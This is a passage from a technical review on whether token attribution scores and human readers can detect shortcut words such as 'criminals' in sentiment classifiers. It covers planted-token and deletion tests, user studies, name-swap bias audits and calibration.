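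That sentence is an unusually bad case. Averaged over the 16 combinations of network and dataset, the overlap was 68 for the norm of the gradient, 56 for integrated gradients and 65 for an estimate of Shapley values. An overlap of 68 means the lists share about 80% of their tokens, and 56 means they share a little over 70%. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 14. The scores are therefore fairly stable, but a developer who checks only the top few tokens could see "criminals" in one version and miss it in the other.

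This counts against the methods only if two models with the same predictions reach them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume this. But one classifier may label a harsh crime review negative because of "boring" and another because of "criminals", and different scores for the two would both be faithful. Zafar and colleagues themselves mention that a text often contains several words that support the same label. On this reading, a token score describes one trained model, so a developer who retrains the classifier has to compute the scores again.

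A second test looks worse for the gradient methods. Zafar and colleagues replaced the trained final layers with random ones and compared the scores before and after. The overlap was 69 for the norm of the gradient, about the same as between two trained versions, and 50 for integrated gradients. Only the Shapley estimate changed a lot, with an overlap of 29. This might mean that gradient scores reveal little about what a classifier learned from its labels. However, some overlap is expected because the researchers left the rest of the network unchanged, so the two models have more in common than two separately trained ones.

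### Planted clues in prompts

BERT-style classifiers take a whole text as input and output a label. Most current language models are decoder-only, which means they produce text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. A developer can use one for sentiment analysis by prompting it for a label, then score the prompt's tokens by their effect on the answer.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) planted an example in the prompt that was known to determine the answer. In one task, the prompt contains examples in which two letters become four, so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number. A single example, in which three letters become five, shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to apply the rule to a new case, and a good attribution method should rank the decisive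 example at or near the top.

The six models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Leaving out one example at a time generally worked best, as expected, since the tasks depend on one decisive example. Among the gradient methods, the simple norm was usually the most accurate, as it was for BERT, and integrated gradients were the least accurate. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. On three of the six tasks, no method was reliable.

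The failures of leaving examples out are relevant to topical words. In another task, the model had to choose either the letter in a certain position or the letter that differed from the rest. Without the decisive example, Gemma 2 2B almost always chose by position, answering 98.0% of the questions correctly when position was the right rule and 0.5% when it wasn't. Removing the decisive example therefore changed little when position was the right rule, and the method ranked that example first in only 56.0% of all cases. The figure was 92.2% on the adding and doubling task, where the model had no such strong default.

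A sentiment classifier could also have a default, such as labeling any sentence without praise as negative. Removing "criminals" from such a sentence may not change the output, even though the classifier also treats the word as negative. The word's score would then be close to zero.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring words

Most recent tests of language models have no planted answer. They delete or replace tokens and check whether those with high scores affect the output most. Basu and Chakraborty's *ICE* keeps the top 20% of tokens and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

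retained share = (s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

Here s is the model's score for its original label when given the kept tokens, an empty text or the full text. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive and an empty text 0.50. If "gorgeous seductive" scores 0.72, the retained share is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. They repeat the calculation for 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of these that the method's selection beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

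Basu and Chakraborty applied this to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On SST-2, with the other tokens deleted, gradient scores had a win rate below 50% for five of the seven. The highest scores often fell on function words at the start of a sentence. Across the seven models, two scoring methods and four English datasets, 18 of 56 combinations did worse than chance. Results were better on IMDB reviews, where gradient scores had win rates of 68% or more for four models.

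How researchers remove words can change whether an explanation method appears faithful. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% when the researchers deleted the remaining tokens, which suggests a faithful method. The win rate was only 42.6%, worse than chance, when they replaced those tokens with tokens from other texts.

Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another flaw in such tests. One version keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives generally high scores keeps more of the text and does better for that reason alone. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and plain gradients kept 21. The random scores did better on the test, 0.132 to 0.087.

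To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) Σ s_i^α = π

where m is the number of tokens, s_i is the score of token i and π is the share of the text that every method has to keep. They test π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results. On average over five datasets, every method then beat random scores at keeping what the model needed.

The reverse test, which removes the tokens with high scores and measures how much the output changes, was less encouraging. On SST-2, random scores beat all eight methods for one of the two main models, and all but Huang and Chan's new method for the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context or the methods misrank the most important words. If the methods misrank them, a developer who reads only the top few words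 could be misled.

Removal tests and planted-token tests can also rank methods differently for the same kind of model. For BERT on ordinary SST-2 sentences, LIME had the highest retained share in *ICE*, 0.617, and gradients had the lowest, 0.394. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens, starting with the highest score, until BERT changed its label. On SST-2 this took 50% of the tokens with the gradient norm and 22% with the Shapley estimate, compared with 61% in random order. But the gradient norm was the best method for finding planted tokens in BERT. Its lack of a sign probably explains much of the difference. In a mixed review, the norm gives high scores both to words that support the label and to words that count against it, and removing the latter doesn't help to change the label. The missing sign matters less with a planted token, because no other word counts against it as strongly.

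Researchers have therefore begun to evaluate the faithfulness tests themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Calculating this requires knowing which explanation is more faithful, which is what the tests are meant to determine. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) addresses this problem by editing models so that the researchers know which of two explanations fits. As of November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because conclusions vary with the task and the model.

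### From "zeroa" to "criminals"

"Zeroa" is easier to find than "criminals". It has no meaning from pre-training and no related words, such as "gang" or "robbery", to share its score. It also determines the label every time under the single-token rule, whereas "criminals" occurs with a negative label in 75% of the constructed reviews. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* criticises tests with invented tokens for covering only such extreme cases.

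Bastings and colleagues note that experimenters could plant an existing word, provided that the data contain no exceptions to the rule. But "criminals" is a partial cue because its link to the label has exceptions. If a planted word matched the label only 75% of the time, a good classifier would weigh it against the rest of the review, and the check for near-perfect accuracy would no longer work. Experimenters would then not know in advance where the word should rank. In a review with "boring" at −3 and "criminals" at −1.10, a faithful method would rank "criminals" second, which is a failure under precision at 1.

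For partial effects, the size of a score matters more than its rank. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful if they predict, within a set tolerance, how much the output changes when the text is altered, and if the model was trained on texts altered in that way. A score of −1.10 meets the first condition if removing the word raises the logit by about 1.10. The second condition rules out many deletion tests, since few classifiers have been trained on sentences like "The documentary follows two who moved to Spain". The planted-token experiments come closer to meeting it, because the models were trained on many texts with the tokens and many without.

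A method that fails to find a decisive token in a short sentence is usually a poor choice for finding weaker ones. There can be exceptions, because a decisive token may push the output so far that the gradient flattens out, which would not happen with a milder word. Success with decisive tokens is also weak evidence that a method will work on milder words. The gradient norm found nearly every planted token in BERT, but that doesn't show that it would give "criminals" a suitable score in a long review full of complaints.

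The results from planted tokens should apply best to sentences like the one about the documentary. It contains no sentiment words, so little besides "criminals" influences the prediction, much as with "zeroa" in an altered review. This is still an extrapolation, because SST-2 and IMDB leave out neutral texts. A developer could check it by planting a token in neutral sentences and repeating the procedure with their classifier.

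## What people conclude from highlighted words

Even if the score for "criminals" is perfectly faithful, people can spot the shortcut only if they read the score correctly and realise that the word should not affect the predicted sentiment. Most software displays token scores as colours, with darker shading on the words that mattered more. Studies have tested how well people read the shading, whether they can tell a bad reason for a prediction from a good one that looks odd, and whether they notice a shortcut they have not been told about.

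### How important a shaded word looks

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences in which each word had a shade of red. The workers rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to a sentiment model. The shades were in fact random. An ideal reader would rate each word by its shade alone, so any other influence on the ratings is a distortion.

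The shade had by far the strongest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word covers a larger coloured area, and then fell. They were higher in short sentences and towards the end of the session. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade. Schuff and colleagues think participants were partly answering an easier question, which was how important the word would be to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter.

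If that is right, readers will tend to underrate a word like "Spielberg", which expresses no sentiment, even when its score is as high as that of "boring". But the effect of sentiment did not recur when 60 other people rated sentences shaded with integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. The effect of word length appeared in both studies and in a German study about fact-checking. Replacing the shading with bars of equal width removed the word-length effect, but most of the other distortions remained.

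### "Problems", "fit" and "Chicago"

Readers who understand a word's score correctly may at first misjudge whether the score is justified. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained a word-count classifier for each of five categories of Amazon products, using 200,000 one-star and five-star reviews per category. "Problems" counted as positive because satisfied buyers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" counted as negative because buyers complain when a part doesn't fit but seldom praise one that does. "Minutes" was positive for car products ("5 minutes to install") and negative for pet products ("broke within minutes").

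These words belong to phrases that express the opinion, though a developer could easily mistake their weights for shortcuts. Changing "problems" to "benefits" in "a year of use without any problems" turns praise into a complaint, while changing "criminals" to "chefs" in the documentary sentence leaves the opinion the same. The classifiers ignored very common words, which usually include "no" and "not", so the weight of "problems" had to stand for the whole phrase "no problems". The weight is legitimate but crude, since the same classifier would count "problems" in a complaint as a sign of praise.

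Qu and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of such puzzling words by giving four to each of 300 online participants. Participants decided whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review, described situations in which a reviewer would use it that way, and said whether the classifier should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes, because leaving the word out made the classifier significantly worse.

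Fifty participants had no help. They got the sentiment right 50% of the time, and in 25% of cases they both got it right and accepted the word as evidence. Both figures are what guessing would produce. The others had a pie chart of the word's positive and negative reviews, 50 sample reviews, a list of short phrases containing the word, or a combination. The table shows where each group did significantly better than the one without help:

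| Help | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted as evidence | Valid situations described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sample reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart alone persuaded people to accept a word but didn't help them explain it. For "criminals", the chart would be 75% negative and would probably persuade them just as well. The experiment included no shortcuts, so someone who accepted every word would have answered the question about evidence perfectly, and the results can't show whether any of these aids helps people reject a shortcut.

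The phrases could also mislead. An algorithm chose phrases that a language model rated as clearly positive or negative, so for "criminals" it might pick "boring criminals" and make the topic look like part of the complaint. The number of reviews containing each phrase would be a useful check, since a legitimate word should appear repeatedly in the same few phrases.

Some words are harder to classify because they can reflect a real pattern that the classifier learned in a form that doesn't transfer. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025), a classifier trained to detect fake reviews of Chicago hotels treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. People who invent a review apparently tend to write out the hotel's full name, including the city. The habit seems real, because city names were also among the strongest signs of fake reviews for hotels in Houston,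 New York and Los Angeles. But a weight on "Chicago" helps little with reviews of Houston hotels. The classifier's F1 score was 0.88 on Chicago hotels and 0.70 on hotels in the other three cities, although other differences between the reviews may have contributed to the gap.

Qu, Guo and Wang also watched eight people judge reviews with such words highlighted. All eight were confused and either ignored the highlights or made up reasons that differed from person to person. When each word came with a possible reason written by a language model, all eight began to think about wider patterns, and most accepted some reasons and rejected others. In an experiment with 220 people, those who had seen such reasons were later better at spotting fake reviews unaided than those who had seen only the words. However, the reasons describe patterns in the data and may not match what the classifier learned.

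### Searching without a suspect

In the studies of "problems" and "Chicago", the researchers pointed people to those words, but a developer checking a new classifier doesn't know which words to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a spurious signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the pictures of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other pictures made the network predict that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

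When a picture contained the tag, heat maps of the pixel scores usually highlighted it, even for networks that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the average was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it, so a developer could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the network used it. For the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35, even on networks that relied on the blur.

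They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The median answers were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
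|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had a warning and also saw concept scores rated the flawed model unfavorably. Concept scores measure how much a class depends on a feature that someone has chosen to test, such as the tag. Without a warning, heat maps lowered the median rating for the flawed model from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't know what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this and argues that some kinds of explanation may reveal unknown signals.

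Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, and results would probably be better with text. A topical word is more like the hospital tag than the blur, because it is distinct and readable. A person who sees "criminals" in dark red in a sentence about moving to Spain may well wonder why. A shortcut based on a review's overall tone or general subject would be more like the blur, because no single highlighted word would reveal it.

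Two of the difficulties probably carry over to text. First, a developer has to look at texts that contain the word. If "criminals" occurs in 2% of reviews, as in the constructed corpus of 10,000, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of not containing it. Second, a high score could be a false alarm, as it was for the tag. To rule that out, the developer would need to score the same sentence with a similar classifier known to ignore the word.

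### When readers improved a text classifier

The original experiments with LIME, which scores words by removing them at random, had a more encouraging result. Ribeiro and colleagues used their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, the one that relied on "Posting" and "Host", and a second version trained after they had removed many such words by hand. To see how well each would do elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages on each subject:

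| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowdworkers who knew a little about religion but were not machine learning experts saw up to six highlighted words in each of six posts for both classifiers. They were good at picking the classifier trained on cleaned data. A developer who relied on held-out accuracy would have picked the other one.

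They did even better when the posts were chosen by an algorithm rather than at random. The algorithm adds up each word's scores across all texts, ignoring signs, and uses the square root of the total as the word's weight. It then repeatedly picks the post that adds the most weight from words not yet shown. If "criminals" scored −1.9 in 20 texts and −0.1 in 60, its weight would be √44, or about 6.6, compared with 1.7 for a word that scored −3.0 in a single text. A developer would therefore be more likely to see a review containing "criminals" than with a random sample.

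In a second experiment, ten workers marked words that the original classifier should stop using. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it once for each worker, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated the process to get 250 versions. Three rounds took less than 11 minutes of work per version and removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of them.

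This doesn't contradict the results for images, because the task was easier. The workers knew that some words had to be deleted, and "Posting" is plainly unrelated to religion. Workers who cleaned a product-review classifier in the same way might well delete "problems" and "fit" too, and make it worse. Agreement between them wouldn't show that the deletions were right, since they would share the same intuitions. In the religion experiment, accuracy on the new web pages showed that the deletions were right. The workers' confidence would be a poor substitute for that test. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), which includes an experiment on correcting the top five words behind a text classifier's decisions, reports that giving feedback affects how accurate people believe a system to be.

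Explanations also helped people in a third LIME experiment, which used images. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue before seeing the explanations and 25 afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Unlike the people who rated the dog-breed classifier, these students had to say how they thought the classifier told the animals apart, which may have prompted them to look for a cue.

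### Highlights or written reasons

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people highlighted words and written explanations for verdicts on whether reviews were fake. On average, participants found the written explanations easier to understand and trusted them more, with mean ratings of 1.31 and 1.22 on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better). Many found the highlights arbitrary, though a few liked how quickly they could read them.

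These ratings measure what people like, not whether they can find a classifier's mistakes. The language model that wrote the reasons followed a prompt based on what ten interviewees look for in a fake review, so its reasons would be convincing even if the classifier hadn't used them. Naveed and colleagues also expect highlighting to work better for sentiment, where single words reveal more about the label.

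*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow incorrect AI suggestions, while highlighting had no significant effect. A fluent explanation of why the documentary review is negative could likewise hide how the word "criminals" influenced the classification.

Studies with people are slow, so researchers sometimes use a language model in place of human readers. This can work for simple judgements. Qu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between a language model's estimates of the sentiment of 600 words and their participants' judgements. Using a language model to test explanations is riskier. One common measure, simulatability, is how well a reader can predict a classifier's output with the help of an explanation, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make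 this prediction without using the explanation. For instance, it could predict "negative" for a harsh review from the text alone. In a more demanding version of the test, the reader predicts the output on an altered text, such as the documentary sentence with "chefs" in place of "criminals".

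## Changing the words and regrouping the test: right answers for wrong reasons

A developer can easily run a classifier on a text and an altered version of it, then compare the outputs. The comparison can expose a shortcut even when the classifier gives the right label.

### A right answer that leans on the topic

Suppose that a word-count classifier has weights of −1.1 for "criminals", −0.4 for "dull" and +0.9 for "delightful", and a weight of zero for every other word (constructed figures). It would score four short reviews like this:

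| Review | Logit | Predicted label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull film about criminals | −0.4 − 1.1 = −1.5 | Negative | Yes |
| A delightful film about criminals | 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 | Negative | No |
| A dull film about chefs | −0.4 | Negative | Yes |
| A delightful film about chefs | +0.9 | Positive | Yes |

The classifier correctly labels the review of the dull film about criminals as negative, but almost three quarters of the logit comes from the topic. "Dull" alone would still have produced a negative label, with a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.82. In the review of the delightful film, the same topic weight cancels the praise and causes an error. Testing the classifier on more reviews of dull crime films would never reveal this, because it gets all of them right.

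A word-swap test does reveal it. The developer replaces "criminals" with another word, leaves the rest of the text as it was, and subtracts one output from the other:

shift = f(text with "chefs") − f(text with "criminals")

The shift is 1.1 for both films, but the label changes only for the delightful one. Counting changed labels shows how often the word affects the outcome. A developer has to look at the logits to find out whether the classifier uses the word at all.

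### Choosing the replacement

The shift depends on both the original word and its replacement. If reviewers of cooking films tend to be generous and "chefs" has a weight of +0.5, replacing "criminals" with "chefs" moves the logit by 1.6, of which only 1.1 is due to "criminals". Comparing "criminals" with the average of many replacements ("dentists", "farmers", "pilots") reduces this problem. The spread among the replacements also shows how much the output moves when any topic changes.

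Replacing a word can change a classifier's label even when the text's sentiment stays the same. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) used software to find people's names in 8,891 English tweets and replaced them with common names from 15 countries. A widely used sentiment classifier labelled more tweets negative after the swap, whatever the country. The increase was 7.9% with Indian names, 5.4% with British names and 5.0% with American ones. Someone who compared the tweets with Indian names only to the originals would therefore attribute to those names an effect that mostly comes from the swapping itself. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that the altered tweets were slightly unlike real ones, so they trust the comparison between countries more than the comparison with the originals.

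They also found that familiarity matters a little. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Among versions of the same tweet, those with higher perplexity tended to get a lower probability of positive sentiment. The overall correlation was weak (−0.14), but it is a reason to replace "criminals" with words that are about as common.

Several cues may also represent the same suspected source of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same social group had only partly overlapping effects on the responses. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier is biased against films about crime should therefore test other crime-related words as well as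 "criminals".

A shift of zero can also mislead, because another word in the review, such as "robbery", may be enough to keep the output unchanged. Replacing both words would expose the shortcut, but each extra replacement makes it less certain that the correct label has stayed the same.

### An early audit of 219 systems

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, ran a test of this kind on 219 systems that fifty teams had entered in a SemEval contest. Each system rated tweets from 0 to 1 for overall sentiment or for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. The teams also had to run their systems on 8,640 extra sentences, whose purpose they learned only after the contest.

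Kiritchenko and Mohammad had built the sentences from eleven templates. One of them produced both "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad". Other versions used first names common among African Americans or European Americans. For each system they compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race, and they set a strict threshold for significance because they were running 438 tests. The results for the 36 systems that rated overall sentiment were:

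| Comparison | Higher scores for the first group | Higher scores for the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| European American and African American names | 29 | 4 | 3 |

Most of the differences were small. In systems with a significant difference, the average was 0.03 or less on the scale from 0 to 1, although the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34.

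Significance in this test depends on whether the shifts mostly go in the same direction, so even large shifts may not be significant. For anger, the twelve systems with no significant gender difference had average shifts of about 0.04 in each direction, more than twice those of the systems with a significant difference. They reacted more strongly to the swap, but inconsistently, so the shifts cancelled out. Someone who looked only at the overall average would have mistaken the most sensitive systems for unbiased ones. It is safer to also report the average size of the shifts, ignoring their signs.

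Four of the templates contain no emotional words, for example "I saw my sister in the market". On these sentences, only five of the 36 sentiment systems showed a significant gender difference, but with just 44 pairs to compare, the test could easily miss a real difference. The average score differences were slightly larger than on the full set, at 0.025 instead of 0.020 where the woman's score was higher and 0.017 instead of 0.014 where the man's was. This fits the idea that words expressing no opinion affect the score more when the rest of the sentence expresses none either.

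The audit can't show where most of the bias came from, because the teams used different training texts, word lists and algorithms. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's own word-count system learned only from the contest's labelled tweets and also showed small differences, so at least some of the bias must have come from those tweets.

### Swapping names in language models

Newer audits apply the same test to language models on a much larger scale. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles. They had seven models classify the sentiment each sentence expressed towards the politician, in six languages. To keep the correct label fixed, they left out sentences that fit only one person, such as those mentioning "US President Donald Trump", and wrote a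 male and a female version of the rest.

Their measure of inconsistency is the entropy of the labels that a sentence gets across all the names, averaged over the sentences. For one sentence it is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of names for which the model chose label *k*. If every name gets the same label, H is 0. If 80% of the names get "neutral" and 20% get "negative", H is 0.72 with logarithms to base 2. The measure only makes sense alongside accuracy, because a model that always answered "neutral" would be perfectly consistent and wrong about two thirds of these sentences.

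All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models tended to favour politicians of the left and centre over those of the right and far right. Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced the real names with invented ones matched for gender, birth year and country of origin. The labels became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. Only the names had changed, so the gain in accuracy suggests that associations with the real names had caused some of the errors.

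Two of the same researchers contributed to a larger audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), which covered 16 models and 1.9 billion data points. It added countries and companies and used generated sentences whose wording determines the correct label. In one, a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for proof, so "not credible" is the right answer whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. For several tasks, the researchers also checked whether names got similar scores in generated and real texts, and most of the correlations were above 0.8.

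Each name's score is the model's output for that name, measured in standard deviations from the average for all the names in the same sentence, and then averaged over the sentences. Across all tasks, including sentiment, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Scores were larger for larger models and smaller for models trained to follow instructions.

A score of −1.26 means that the model's output for North Korea was usually well below its output for other countries, but it doesn't measure the difference in probability. The scores could look the same even if a model's probabilities for all countries were within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. Large models could also get larger scores just by ranking the names more consistently from one sentence to the next. That probably doesn't fully explain their larger scores, because the 2025 study averaged the predicted labels themselves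 and also found stronger biases in larger models.

Neither audit includes the leading models of late 2026. Both swap only the names of particular people, places and companies, so they don't show whether language models treat a common noun like "criminals" in the same way. Tests for such nouns would be easy to produce, since a language model can write both the test sentences and the swapped versions, as in *BTC-SAM* (2025), which tests sentiment classifiers.

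The variety of the test sentences matters as much as their number. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence. The task involved no sentiment labels, but across 300,000 responses, the models' preferences depended heavily on the sentence. The shift a swap causes in one template, such as "A dull film about …", is therefore a poor guide to what the same swap would do in others.

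### From a correlation to verified reliance

A word-swap audit starts with words that someone already suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, the automated search that found no topical shortcuts in film reviews, finds candidate words itself and then tests whether the classifier uses them. If "criminals" were the candidate, the procedure would run as follows.

The first step would be to check the correlation between the word and the negative label in two separate samples. In each sample, the odds of a negative label must be at least 1.5 times as high for reviews that contain the word as for reviews that don't. For example, if 60 negative and 20 positive reviews in a balanced corpus contain "criminals", the odds are about three times as high.

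The next step is to test the classifier only on texts that contain the word but whose correct label is the opposite of the sentiment associated with it. Here those are the 20 positive reviews containing "criminals". Suppose the classifier labels nine of them (45%) negative but makes that mistake with only 5% of positive reviews that don't contain the word. "Criminals" may then be causing the errors, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because positive reviews of crime films may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as the violent plots they describe.

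To separate these explanations, Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model edit the texts to remove the word without changing the correct label. A program confirms that the word is gone, and another language model checks the label. They count the classifier's reliance on the word as verified if the probability of the suspected label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

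In the main experiment, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Ten patterns passed the correlation check, and editing confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. The two models had learned from the same data, so the correlations alone could not have predicted the difference.

The one pattern that failed for both models had the strongest correlation, with odds ten times as high. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is surely true, but this case is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 edited texts, so the pattern may have failed only because the test was too small. The probability still fell by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that passed for BERT.

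For sentiment, editing confirmed 0 of 5 patterns on SST-2 and 0 of 8 on IMDB, but these were patterns of sentiment words, so topical words remain untested. Topical words would suit the method better than a word like "excellent", because changing "criminals" to "chefs" removes the suspected word without needing an equivalent to replace it.

The quality of the edits to reviews is also uncertain. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label, but those edits came from the sentence pairs and from online comments labelled for toxicity.

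### When the style gives the label away

When a shortcut depends on a text's overall style, there is no single word to swap, but regrouping the test texts can still expose it. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues showed this in a workshop paper, *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026). They had a language model rewrite SST-2 sentences in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. In the training data, positive sentences were mostly in slang and negative ones mostly Shakespearean, with a 90/10 split in the strongest version. The test sentences had random styles, which made four groups, one for each combination of label and style.

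With the 90/10 split, overall accuracy was about 0.90 for both BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Worst-group accuracy was about 0.27 for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2.

These figures must come from more than one set of test sentences. With four groups of about equal size, a worst-group accuracy of 0.27 limits overall accuracy to (3 + 0.27)/4 = 0.82, and a worst-group accuracy of zero limits it to 0.75. The 0.90 presumably comes from sentences that follow the training pattern. A classifier that used only the style would get 90% of those sentences right and misclassify every sentence whose style conflicted with its sentiment. GPT-2's results are close to that.

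Any classifier that learns from such data can be expected to lose some accuracy in the worst group. With a 90/10 split, the style alone shifts the logit by ln 9 = 2.2, so even a statistically optimal classifier would misclassify mildly worded opinions written in the style that usually goes with the opposite label. For "criminals", with a 60/20 split, the shift is ln 3 = 1.1, which a clear opinion outweighs more easily. The style also affects nearly every word of a sentence, which probably makes it much easier to learn than a single topical word.

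GPT-2 seems to have done worse partly because of how it produced its labels. BERT estimates the probability of each label given the text. Kasa and colleagues used GPT-2 as a generative classifier, which calculates how probable the whole text would be under each label and chooses the label that makes the text more probable. In their view, a generative classifier has to account for everything in the text, including its style. A harsh sentence in slang gets a low probability as a negative text because the negative training texts were nearly all Shakespearean. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that generative classifiers avoid such shortcuts, but Kasa and colleagues object that its evidence comes mostly from images.

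BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and pre-training, and the text experiments used a single random seed. Better evidence for this explanation comes from artificial data, where Kasa and colleagues compared two small networks of similar size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) and the generative one again did worse.

On the toxicity comments, they also had GPT-2 read the text first and then predict the label as the next token, which is closer to how people usually prompt a language model for a sentiment label. This raised the pre-trained model's worst-group accuracy from 0.328 to 0.406, compared with 0.448 for BERT. Generative GPT-2's poor result on SST-2 is therefore not a good estimate of how prompted language models would do.

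### Well calibrated on a shortcut

Developers sometimes take accurate confidence as a sign that a classifier is reliable. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

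Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin *b* and n is the total number.

A classifier can have a calibration error of zero and still rely entirely on a shortcut. The one-word classifier gives every review containing "criminals" a 75% probability of being negative, and 75% of those reviews are negative. Its confidence matches its accuracy because it has learned the correlation exactly. On a website for fans of crime films, 75% of such reviews might be positive. The classifier would still be 75% confident in "negative" but right only 25% of the time, a calibration error of 50 percentage points.

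Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in BERT, RoBERTa and three other models on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if the three tokens with the highest integrated gradients scores in the text were among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. They report that models with lower calibration error tended to make more shortcut predictions.

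The evidence for a general tendency is weak. Their definition counts "awesome" as a shortcut in "This is awesome!", so it mixes sentiment words with topical ones. On tweets labelled for sentiment, BERT fits the pattern, with shortcuts in 80.5% of predictions and an error of 0.02, and so does DeBERTa, with 75.3% and 0.09. RoBERTa doesn't, because it had the lowest share, 72.9%, but an error of only 0.03.

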